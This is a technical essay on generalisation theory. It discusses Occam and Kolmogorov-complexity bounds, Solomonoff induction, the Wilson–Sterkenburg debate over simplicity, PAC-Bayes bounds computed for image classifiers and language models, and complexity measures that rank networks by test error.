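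Wilson puts the length of a typical compiler at kilobytes at most and calls this negligible beside datasets that can run to terabytes, but it is not negligible with 60,000 labels. A one-kilobyte compiler adds 8,000 bits to the description of the 8,000-bit function and raises its limit from 0.22 to 0.30. A ten-kilobyte compiler raises it to 0.71. With a billion examples, the limit would be only about half a percentage point even with the larger compiler.

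In the theorem, we also choose the two languages first and then consider all strings. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that if we fix the string first, its complexity can differ by any amount between two languages. For example, anyone can design a general-purpose language in which one short command prints a particular billion random digits.

This matters when deciding which of several fitting functions is simplest. In Lattimore and Hutter's four-digit example, "always 0" and "the first digit" both fit the eight training inputs. Both have very short programs in any ordinary language, and the lengths of those programs differ by less than the length of a typical compiler, so the invariance theorem does not determine which is shorter. A description-length bound also sets almost the same limit for both, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

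### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed a method of prediction in 1964 that uses all computable hypotheses at once. The task is to predict a sequence of bits one at a time, giving a probability for the next bit based on those seen so far. Each hypothesis μ_i is a computable rule that assigns a probability to every sequence, and it has a positive weight w_i. The weights sum to at most one, and in the usual version hypotheses with shorter programs have larger weights, such as 2^(−K(μ_i)). The method assigns a sequence x the probability

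ξ(x) = w_1 μ_1(x) + w_2 μ_2(x) + …

Its probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. Each new bit multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the bit, so hypotheses that predict badly lose influence. (The version that Leonid Levin later made rigorous also includes programs that may stop printing, which complicates the mathematics.)

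The total ξ(x) is at least as large as any one of its terms, so ξ(x) ≥ w_i μ_i(x) on every sequence. Define a predictor's loss on each bit as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. The method's total loss then exceeds that of hypothesis i by at most log₂(1/w_i) bits, however long the sequence. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints the sequence and the corresponding hypothesis has weight 2^(−1,000). This hypothesis predicts every bit with certainty, so its loss is zero and the method's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. The method loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times in an infinite sequence.

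Solomonoff's convergence theorem also covers random sources. If a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, then with μ-probability 1 the method's probabilities for the next bit converge to the probabilities under μ.

The predictions converge only on data that the source produces, and the weights need not concentrate on the program that generated the data. Suppose a fair coin decides the first bit of a sequence, and it comes out 0. One program copies the first bit for ever, while another prints zeros for ever after any first bit. Both give the same probability to every bit in the sequence, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The method predicts the next zero almost perfectly, but the data cannot be used to determine which program correctly describes how the sequence would have continued after a 1. The prior still determines their relative weight.

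The theorem also allows exceptional sequences with a total probability of zero, and it gives no guarantee when the source is not computable. Two versions of the method based on different programming languages both converge to a computable source with probability 1, but Sterkenburg notes that on some sequences their predictions never converge to each other.

No computable method can match the guarantee. For any computable predictor, a program can repeatedly find and print a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it. Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt at a formal logic of induction. Solomonoff's method is therefore not computable, and any program that approximates it loses the universal guarantee.

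Sterkenburg also questions what the preference for short programs contributes. The proof of convergence needs only the inequality ξ(x) ≥ w_i μ_i(x), which holds for any positive weights. A prior could give its largest weights to long programs and still converge on every computable source, though it would take longer on sources with short programs.

### Short descriptions for contorted functions

The generalisation bound allows the same freedom. Suppose somebody creates a function g by rolling a ten-sided die once for every possible image, before seeing any data. A new code can use the string "0" for g and, for every other function, "1" followed by its old description. Because g now has a one-bit description, the bound limits g's generalisation gap to about 0.55 percentage points with 60,000 examples, and this limit is as valid as any other. The descriptions of all other functions become one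 bit longer, which hardly changes their limits.

The function g is still useless. It mislabels about 90% of the training images, and the bound only shows that it mislabels at most about 91% of new ones. In a finite class, the theorem would hold even if we rearranged the code so that the functions with the shortest programs had the longest descriptions.

The proof requires only that the weights are fixed in advance and sum to at most one. The functions need not be simple in the ordinary sense. Because of the limit on the sum, at most 2^L functions can have descriptions of L bits or fewer. A function with a short description therefore belongs to a small class fixed before seeing the data, and such a class is unlikely to contain a function that fits many examples by luck. The bound for a single function can be read as a bound for the small class that contains it.

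Simplicity becomes relevant when we ask whether the bound will be small in practice, which requires a function with a short description to fit the training data. This would happen under the code that favours g if the labels matched the die rolls, and under an ordinary programming language if the labels followed a pattern that a short program can express. Most people would reasonably consider the second far more likely, but this is a belief about the data rather than part of the theorem.

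A prior over an infinite class must favour some functions over others, because weights that sum to at most one must shrink towards zero. Sterkenburg observes that every prior favours short descriptions in some code. Advice to prefer simple functions therefore has no content until someone specifies the code.

### Wilson and Goldblum: a soft preference and structured data

Wilson distinguishes two kinds of inductive bias: a restriction bias, which excludes functions from the class, and a soft inductive bias, which keeps them all but favours some over others, even when they fit the data equally well.

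An example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of x, such as γ^j times the square of the j-th coefficient, with γ above 1. If the data lie on a straight line, many choices of coefficients fit exactly, but of these the straight line has the lowest penalty. Wilson fitted a penalised polynomial of degree 15 to three regression problems of varying complexity, using training sets of different sizes. It did at least as well as ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and 15 in every case. A version of degree 150 described structured data reasonably well and could also fit pure noise exactly, the combination that seemed so puzzling in neural networks.

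The argument that Wilson and Goldblum make for neural networks has three premises:

- A function that fits the training data and has a short description has a small generalisation gap.
- The labels in real datasets follow patterns that have short descriptions.
- A large network can express almost any function, but among the functions that fit the data, training tends to return one with a short description.

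If all three are true, networks should generalise well on real data, even though they can also memorise random labels.

The Occam bound is the premise that links short descriptions to small gaps. To test the premise about real labels, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in datasets. A classifier that gives probability p to the correct label can encode that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. They added the bits needed to store the classifier and the decoding program, then compared the total with the length of a plain list of labels. The total was well below the length of the list on most of the tabular datasets they tried, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it was short enough to rule out uniformly random labels with very high confidence. They also proved a version of the no-free-lunch theorem. When the labels are uniformly random, with high probability no classifier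 whose description is short compared with the dataset can fit them appreciably better than guessing.

These results rule out the uniform weighting behind Wolpert's theorem, but so would any large dataset on which a compact classifier clearly beats guessing. Benchmark datasets are also an unusual sample of possible problems, because people assemble them expecting there to be something to learn.

As evidence for the premise about training, Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-3 on number sequences. They built the sequences from small formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the bias towards simple sequences was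 stronger in the largest version than in the smallest. This bias could come from the vast amount of human text GPT-3 was trained on, but GPT-2 networks with random weights were also biased towards simple, repetitive sequences.

Goldblum and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on tables of data about subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays. They arranged each row as a small image, with one pixel per feature. Convolutional networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related. The tables had no such structure, but the networks still generalised well. This suggests that part of their inductive bias is useful well beyond images, though it does not show that this part is a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity.

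### Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn: the missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues think that such accounts leave a gap in the explanation. Their argument also rests on three premises:

- Theorems connect the low capacity of a function class to a small generalisation gap, without any assumption that simple functions are more likely to be accurate.
- Whether an individual function is simple depends on the language used to describe it.
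- No theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation.

They conclude that preferring simple functions relies on an assumption about the data. Calling the preference "Occam's razor" makes this assumption look like an application of an established principle.

The Occam bound relates the description length of a single function to that function's gap, but it does not refute the claim that no theorem exists. In their footnotes, Sterkenburg and colleagues classify Wilson's theorem as a bound for structural risk minimisation, the classical practice of penalising larger classes. They write that the related bounds for compressed networks depend on a prior, and are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under that prior. So they are denying that any theorem rewards simplicity itself, as distinct from a large weight in the chosen prior, and the function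 g, with its one-bit description, shows that they are right.

Wilson and Goldblum make the good reply that classes are in the same position, since the classical guarantee does not require simple functions either. Like the classical bound, the Occam bound holds without assuming that simple functions suit the data. A function of 8,000 bits has a gap of at most about 0.22 under every training distribution. We need such an assumption only if we want a low true risk, because some short function must then fit the data. In classical theory, likewise, a small class is useful only if it contains an accurate function. For the gap, the contrast between classes and individual functions is therefore weaker than Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest.

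Their best reply is that a small class guarantees a small gap before training, whatever the labels turn out to be. A flexible network with a soft preference for short functions offers no such guarantee, as the random-label experiments showed. We can apply the Occam bound only after training, once we know how short the trained function's description is. To explain why networks generalise on photographs, we therefore have to explain why short functions fit photographs, which the theorem does not explain.

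This reply seems correct, but Goldblum and colleagues could accept most of it. They write that a preference for low complexity is sufficient because real-world labelings "tend to have low complexity". They state the assumption openly, so the charge of hiding it doesn't apply to them. It fits accounts that present the preference for simple functions as good in itself better.

Wilson can appeal to the invariance theorem on the choice of language, while Sterkenburg and colleagues hold that the choice is itself part of the inductive bias. Which position is right depends on the amount of data. Switching between ordinary languages makes almost no difference to the bound when the sample is very large, but it can determine which function counts as simpler when the sample is small or when two fitting functions differ by only a few bits.

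Sterkenburg and colleagues also ask whether a penalty based on Kolmogorov complexity is new or just another form of regularisation, in which a method gives up some fit to obtain a simpler function. Wilson replies that structural risk minimisation can build in a soft bias, but that people normally use it to limit capacity, whereas a soft bias can also choose among functions that fit the data perfectly. The theorem is compatible with both views, because it holds for the returned function whether or not the method penalised long descriptions.

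### What noise adds to a description

Wilson's further claim that these bounds account for benign overfitting is weak when labels are noisy. Suppose 10% of 60,000 labels are wrong, each replaced at random by one of the other nine classes. Even if the correct labels are given, recording the errors takes about 0.79 bits per example. By the counting argument used earlier for random labels, a function that fits every noisy label almost certainly needs about 47,000 bits or more under any code fixed in advance. The sharper bound on its true risk is then at least 42%, whereas benign overfitting means a true risk close to 10%. More data would not help, because the errors would still take about 0.79 bits per example. With 1% of the labels wrong, the bound is at least about 7.5%.

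Wilson gives evidence that the bounds at least get worse when generalisation does. A Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian method for fitting functions, can fit CIFAR-10 exactly even with some of the labels altered, and its accuracy on new images declines steadily as more labels are altered. The marginal likelihood, which is the probability that the prior would generate the training labels, also falls, so bounds based on it rise. But if a bound is loose throughout, its rise does not explain how a function can fit so much noise and still predict nearly as well as possible.

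### Where the assumption about data could come from

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the assumption that simple functions suit real data. One is that the world itself is simple, which they find hard to defend as such a general claim. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence for a simple world, but that using a simple world to explain that success reverses the argument. Another is that the way people collect, sort and label data may leave simple patterns for a network to find. This seems a plausible partial explanation for curated photographs, but a weaker one for text gathered from the internet.

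Sterkenburg and colleagues also discuss assumptions that apply only to particular domains. They cite Batterman and Woodward, who argue that natural images have specific statistical regularities that deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite Teney and colleagues, who report that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks is nearly optimal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, including learning from tables. This is compatible with the good results of Goldblum and colleagues on tabular data, because a convolutional network can have a small generalisation gap on a table of airline delays even if a method with a different bias makes fewer mistakes on the same table.

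## PAC-Bayes bounds and the figures computed for real models

The description-length bound is vacuous for a large network stored with every bit of its weights. Most of those bits make no practical difference, because small changes to the weights usually leave the predictions almost unchanged. PAC-Bayes bounds use this by covering a region of weight settings rather than a single one. The name combines "probably approximately correct", an older term for guarantees of this kind, with Bayesian statistics. David McAllester proved early theorems of this type in the late 1990s.

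### A prior and a posterior over weights

A PAC-Bayes bound involves two probability distributions over weight settings. The user fixes the prior, P, before seeing the sample, and it need not express anyone's beliefs. The user then chooses the posterior, Q, after seeing the sample, by any method, not just Bayes' rule. Both are commonly normal distributions, with P centred on the network's random starting weights and Q on its trained weights.

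The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far Q has moved from P:

KL(Q‖P) = the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)), for weights w drawn from Q

The KL divergence is zero if Q and P are the same, and it grows as Q concentrates on weights that are improbable under P. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training moves it to 1, and the network works equally well if it is off by about 0.1. A normal posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 then has a KL divergence from the prior of 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, compared with the 32 bits used to store the weight. If the network needed the weight to within 0.01, the divergence would be 4.6 nats. A weight that the network doesn't need can keep its prior distribution and add nothing. When the weights vary independently, their divergences add up, so a network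 with a million weights can have a small total if most of them hardly matter.

If Q puts all its probability on one function f, the divergence is ln(1/P(f)), the same quantity as in the description-length bound. But under a Gaussian prior, any single setting of real-valued weights has probability zero, which would make the divergence infinite, so Q has to be spread out over many settings.

### McAllester's bound

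With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies the following inequality, as Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain state it in *Bound to Disagree* (2026):

R(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

R(Q) is the average true risk of functions drawn from Q, and R_S(Q) is their average empirical risk. The logarithm containing δ allows for unlucky samples and is usually small. It is 9.2 for 60,000 examples and δ = 5%. With that many examples, a divergence of 5,000 nats limits the gap between the two risks to about 20 percentage points. A limit below 10 points requires a divergence under 1,200 nats.

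The proof starts with a function fixed in advance, for which the average of e^(2n × gap²) over samples is at most 2√n. Since P does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds if we also average over functions drawn from P. Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, so for all but a fraction δ of samples, the average of e^(2n × gap²) under P is at most 2√n/δ. To move from P to Q, the proof uses the fact that the average of any quantity φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^φ under P. Setting φ = 2n × gap² and taking the square root gives the bound. The inequality between P and Q holds for every Q at once, so the user can choose Q after looking at the data.

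The guarantee covers a randomised predictor, which draws new weights from Q for each prediction. A guarantee for one particular network, such as the one at the centre of Q, needs a further argument. That network could in principle be much worse than its neighbours, because a single setting of the weights has no effect on the average over Q. A majority vote among networks drawn from Q has at most twice the randomised predictor's error, because whenever the vote is wrong on an input, at least half of the networks are wrong on it too.

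The prior P may depend on data that isn't used to compute the bound. Many researchers therefore train a network on part of their data, centre P on the result, and compute the bound on the rest. This can make the divergence between the posterior and P tiny, but the bound then resembles an ordinary test on held-out data.

### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy published the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They used 55,000 MNIST images, with the digits merged into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. After training a network by SGD, they put a normal distribution around each weight, then adjusted the centres and widths by gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They centred the prior on the random starting weights, so its centre did not depend on the data. They chose its width from a list fixed in advance, which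 added a small term to the bound through the union bound.

For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats. The randomised network mislabelled 2.8% of the training images and 3.4% of the test images, and the bound was 16.1%. This bound comes from a sharper version of McAllester's formula, which would itself give about 24%. The sharper version compares the two error rates by their own KL divergence, which helps when errors are rare. The original network, without the added noise, had a test error of 1.8%, but the bound does not apply to it. On random labels the divergence was roughly forty times as large and the bound was vacuous, so the method distinguishes real labels from random ones, which bounds based on the whole function class could not do.

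In 2019, Zhou and colleagues returned to single networks and compressed them by removing many weights and rounding the others to a few allowed values. They then counted the remaining bits, reducing the count somewhat for weights that tolerate noise. Their bound on the compressed network's classification error was 46% for a small ten-class MNIST network. For a network trained on ImageNet it was 96.5%, barely below the 99.9% error rate of guessing.

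Lotfi and colleagues improved on this in 2022 by making the network easy to compress from the start. They trained only a short vector of numbers, which a fixed random matrix converts into changes to all the weights. Storing the network requires only the vector, rounded and encoded so that common values take fewer bits. Wilson cites their bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight for a model with millions of parameters. That bound uses a prior trained on part of the CIFAR-10 training set, and it rises to 58.2% with a prior that uses no data.

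### Language models: documents, then tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. PAC-Bayes bounds are difficult to apply here because the loss can be arbitrarily large when the model gives the correct token a probability close to zero, and because successive tokens are not independent.

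Lotfi and colleagues dealt with both in 2024. They mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so that no token has a probability near zero, and they treated whole documents as the independent examples. To shorten the description, they used SubLoRA, which combines the random-matrix method with LoRA, which trains a small correction to each weight matrix and keeps the original weights fixed. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 124 million weights, they certified a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token on new documents from the training distribution. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens gives 15.62 bits. However, the certified model performed poorly. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that such bounds require compressing a model more than a hundredfold, which severely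 degrades its performance.

A second 2024 paper by Lotfi and colleagues treated each token as a data point, which made the sample far larger and gave non-vacuous bounds for compressed models with as many as 70 billion weights. The change also weakened the guarantee. The new bound limits the average loss on next tokens redrawn from their true distribution, with every context in the training text kept fixed. A model that had memorised how each training sentence continues would do badly by this measure, so the bound rules out one kind of overfitting. But it gives no guarantee for contexts that are not in the training text, which include nearly every passage of a new document.

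Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound for compute-optimal models. These have the balance of size and training data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, about 20 tokens per weight. Let N be the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, b the number of bits kept per weight and V the vocabulary size. The complexity C is roughly (N/D) × b × ln 2, and with high probability

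certified loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

Σ measures how much the loss on each token differs from its expected value under the model's predicted distribution, √(2C) accounts for smoothing the predictions, and the quantisation gap is the extra training loss from rounding the weights. The bound applies to the rounded and smoothed model and uses a prior chosen without the training text.

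In the worked example, each weight keeps 3 bits and C is about 0.1. The training loss is about 2 nats, and the four added terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, which gives a bound of about 3.8 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45. Guessing gives a loss of almost 11 nats. Earlier token-level bounds depended on the square root of C, which would make the leading term about 2.5 nats instead of 1.2.

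Finzi and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, and concluded that the bound improves with scale. For compute-optimal models, the ratio N/D stays the same while Σ and the quantisation gap shrink. But those two terms account for only 0.13 of the 1.8 nats in the worked example, so a large improvement needs fewer bits per weight. They argue that this is possible because the information a model takes in grows more slowly than its number of weights.

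### Certifying the original network through a surrogate

All the bounds so far cover an altered network. Bazinet and colleagues certify the original one, using a surrogate as Negrea and colleagues did, but with every term computable. Let f be the network of interest and h a simpler one with a good bound. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + the probability that f and h give different labels

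Measuring disagreement requires only new inputs from the same distribution, not their correct labels. The researchers set aside about 10,800 MNIST images and 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure it. The table shows their bounds on the original network's classification error, in per cent, at 99% confidence.

| How they certified the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
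| Compression with SubLoRA | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Pick-To-Learn (training on a few selected examples) | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.50 | 5.84 |

A norm bound for the same networks was in the hundreds of millions of per cent on MNIST and far higher on CIFAR-10. Another existing bound, which divides the inputs into regions, was 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10.

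The best results come from the method that uses the least theory. It trains a surrogate on a random subset of the data and tests it on the remaining examples, so the bound does not depend on the surrogate's complexity. The compression and PAC-Bayes methods also depend heavily on held-out data, and in effect both tested a trained network on images it had not seen. For CIFAR-10, the compression method started from a network trained on half of the training set and added a correction of about 0.03 kilobytes, which improved the network only marginally, if at all. The PAC-Bayes prior was a network trained on 60% or 70% of the training set, and the posterior moved only 1.62 nats away from it.

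Bazinet and colleagues also computed bounds for two language models they had trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The loss they bounded has a maximum of 0.18. For DistilBERT, the bound was 0.059 and the measured loss was 0.012, so the bound is informative. For GPT-2, the bound was 0.152, not far from the maximum, and the measured loss was 0.010. Their method can also compare two versions of a model when neither has a useful bound of its own. Rounding the weights of these classifiers to 4 bits raised the error rate by at most about 2 percentage points, which could help connect bounds for compressed models to the models people use.

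### Counting sparse features

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) measure complexity by a model's internal features instead of its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. They collect the set of features that ever become active on separate calibration text. The bound depends on how many sets of that size one could choose from the dictionary.

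GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B were tested on 70,000 held-out sequences of 32 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. The loss is calculated after mixing the model's predictions half and half with uniform guessing. For GPT-2, the 95% bound was 14.84 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 and a loss of 15.62 for uniform guessing. For Gemma, the bound was 13.60, compared with a measured loss of 6.43 and a loss of 17.97 for guessing. The bounds apply to the original models and include a term for the difference the autoencoder makes.

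Sparsity contributes little to these figures. GPT-2's active pool contained 24,399 of the 24,576 features in its dictionary, and Gemma's contained 98% of its own. The logarithm of the number of ways to leave out 177 features is about 1,050, but the paper's approximation gives about 24,600. With the exact count, the complexity term for GPT-2 would fall from about 7 bits to 1.4. If the pool were the whole dictionary, there would be only one possible choice and the term would vanish, though the model would be no simpler. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also omit a small correction for estimating how often new text activates features outside the pool.

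They acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the frozen model gives a tighter bound, but say theirs explains generalisation in terms of compressible representations. The arithmetic gives little support to that explanation. They also found that Gemma needed less calibration text than GPT-2 and attribute this to larger models learning more compressible features, but a comparison of two models with different dictionaries is not enough to establish that.

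### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes answers that pass more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) computes bounds for this kind of training with Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion weights. The original model is the fixed starting point, so only the change to it has to be described.

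Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher model by reinforcement learning, with a large correction to the weights. They then trained a student model to imitate the teacher through a much smaller correction of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five values. The bound applies to the student, which kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. Because the student samples its tokens at random, they treated the random numbers used for sampling as part of the input. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the weights, so the usual proof applies.

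The last column of the table, calculated from their formula, shows how many percentage points the accuracy guaranteed at 95% confidence is below the measured accuracy.

| Task | Training prompts | Description length (bits) | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

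The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points higher than the original model's measured accuracy, so the bounds show an improvement on new prompts from the same distribution.

The training settings make this less impressive than it looks. Teacher and student each trained for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so a final run used at most 25,600 prompts. The mathematics bound counts all 456,285 prompts, most of which were not used in training. This is valid, since the theorem holds however little of the sample the model depends on, but the unused prompts were in effect a large test set. With a sample of only 25,600 prompts, the deduction for mathematics would be about 39 points.

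Two assumptions are also open to doubt. The starting model must not depend on the sample, but several of the datasets were public well before Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, and its original training may have included them. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility. The prompts must also be independent, but the database task has about 150 questions for each of its 16,583 databases, so the guarantee for that task is more plausible for new questions about those databases than for new databases.

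### Choosing a prompt

A bound can also cover the choice of a prompt for a model with fixed weights. Each prompt then defines a function, and a language model supplies the prior by giving natural-sounding prompts a higher probability. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, applied this to Gemini 2.0 Flash on the task of classifying online comments as hate speech or not. They conditioned the prior on a short handwritten description of the task and searched for a prompt that minimised the bound. The search returned "Is this hate speech?", which has a negative log-probability of 17.4 nats under that prior. A long prompt chosen for accuracy alone had a negative log-probability of 83.3 nats and an error bound of 163%.

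The best limit on the error rate was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and the measured test error was 11.2%. The limit applies to the unmodified model with that prompt, but it may be too low. Madras and colleagues give the sample size as 160, for which their formula yields about 61%, above the 50% error expected from random guessing. The reported figure fits a sample of about 254. The search also tested promising prompts on more comments than poor ones, while the theorem assumes a sample of fixed size. In another run, they fitted the prior to prompts that had done well on the same task, which is valid only if those prompts came from separate data.

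### Ten thousand fresh examples

The one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives a much simpler guarantee from a held-out test set. With 10,000 fresh examples and 95% confidence, the true risk exceeds the measured error by at most √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. This bound applies to the deployed model itself, whatever its size, and doesn't require a prior. For low error rates, exact binomial calculations give a smaller margin.

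The table compares this with the bounds above. The middle column is the reported bound minus the measured value, and the right-hand column is the margin from Hoeffding's inequality for a fresh labelled sample at the same confidence (95% for Dziugaite and Roy).

| Certified predictor | Margin in the reported bound | Margin from fresh examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy, randomised MNIST network | 12.7 points | 1.2 points (10,000 images) |
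| Bazinet and colleagues, original CIFAR-10 network | 11.5 points | 1.6 points (9,000 images) |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, GPT-2 Small | 7.5 bits | 0.08 bits (70,000 sequences) |
| Zhu and colleagues, compressed student | 6–11 points | 1.9 points (4,096 prompts) |
| Madras and colleagues, Gemini with a chosen prompt | 35.6 points | 8.5 points (160 comments) |

The earlier calculation for 100 million models showed that the guarantee weakens only slowly with the number of models tried on one test set. The check is even simpler for language models that see each piece of text once, because their loss on each batch, measured before they train on it, is a loss on new text.

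### What a training-set bound adds

A bound computed on the training set leaves all the data available for training, which matters when labels are scarce. But the tightest bounds for images give up this advantage, because they train the prior or the surrogate on one part of the data and compute the bound on another. Labels were scarce in the prompt experiment, but testing on 160 fresh comments would still have given a much smaller margin than the bound did. Bazinet and colleagues have a better practical case, since their bound can use unlabelled examples, which are often easy to get, while an ordinary test set needs labels. Zhu and colleagues hope that organisations will use such bounds to verify specialised models before deploying them, but testing on a few thousand held-out prompts would be more accurate.

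Some proponents use the bound as a training objective. Dziugaite and Roy did so to find their posterior. Madras and colleagues found that prompts optimised for the bound with an informative prior had lower test errors than a prompt optimised for accuracy. However, as they point out, the 95% confidence intervals all overlapped, so the experiment doesn't show that the method improves accuracy.

The main reason to compute PAC-Bayes bounds is to explain generalisation, which a test set only measures. Wilson argues that the bounds give a formal sense in which enormous models are simple, and that they support building learners with a soft inductive bias. Finzi and colleagues ask why the generalisation gap does not come to dominate the loss as language models grow. A formula in terms of model size, data and bits per weight could answer that question, which no single test result could do.

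This seems to me the best reason to compute such bounds. In the 2017 experiment, the same procedure found a large region of good weights near the starting point when the labels were real, but not when they were random. That difference is informative about what training on real labels does, and a test score alone would not have revealed it. A 16.1% bound explains most of the difference between guessing and a 3.4% error rate, but not why the error is 3.4% rather than 15%. The bound also takes the result of training as given, so it cannot explain why SGD ended up in such a region.

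For fine-tuned models, the explanation covers only the fine-tuning. The mathematics student's 7,726 bits describe how it differs from Qwen3.5-4B, and this small number helps to explain why the fine-tuning did not overfit. Nearly all of the student's ability to follow a mathematical argument comes from the 4 billion weights it started with, which the bound treats as part of the prior.

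## Complexity measures as predictors of test error

A bound that is too loose to guarantee anything can still be informative if it is higher for networks that generalise worse. Suppose three networks have true risks of 5%, 10% and 15%. Bounds of 500%, 600% and 700% are all vacuous, but they rank the networks correctly. Bounds of 17%, 16% and 15.5% are valid and much closer to the true risks, but they reverse the order. The first set is more useful for studying why some networks generalise better, even though only the second provides a meaningful guarantee.

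*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which describes a contest on predicting generalisation, makes the same point about vacuous bounds. Researchers call a number used in this way a complexity measure. They calculate it from the trained network, and sometimes from its training data or the course of training, but never from held-out examples. It should be larger when the generalisation gap is larger. Some complexity measures are bounds with the constants left out, while others have no theorem behind them.

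### Ranking ten thousand networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested about 40 complexity measures. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values for each of seven hyperparameters. The hyperparameters, which are set before training, were depth, width, optimiser, learning rate (the size of each gradient step), batch size, dropout and weight decay. They aimed to stop every run at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss could have predicted which networks generalised better. Repeat runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

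Each measure was scored by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A τ of 0.4 means that the measure ranks 70% of the pairs correctly.

A measure can get a high τ just by tracking one hyperparameter, such as depth. Deeper networks in this collection usually had smaller generalisation gaps, so a measure based only on depth, with ties broken at random, would have a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore calculated a second score, Ψ, by comparing only networks that differed in a single hyperparameter and averaging the results over all seven hyperparameters. The depth-only measure has a Ψ of only 0.11.

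| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variation between gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |

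The best measure ordered about three-quarters of the controlled pairs correctly. For comparison, ranking networks by their actual gaps plus random noise of about 2 percentage points gives a τ of 0.714 and a Ψ of 0.487.

The spectral bound, a norm bound that multiplies together the layers' stretching factors, did much worse than chance at predicting the generalisation gap. Networks with higher spectral bounds usually had smaller gaps, especially when they differed in depth. The norm measures also did badly when dropout varied, because raising dropout usually reduced the gap but increased most of the norms.

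Even Ψ measures only correlation. A higher learning rate might lower both the sharpness and the gap without either affecting the other. Jiang and colleagues tried to account for this by checking whether each measure still predicted the gap after controlling for up to two hyperparameters. Relative sharpness again predicted the gap best.

### The worst setting instead of the average

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's performance across settings, because a good average can hide complete failure in some of them. A theory that claims to explain generalisation across a range of settings should make reasonable predictions in all of them.

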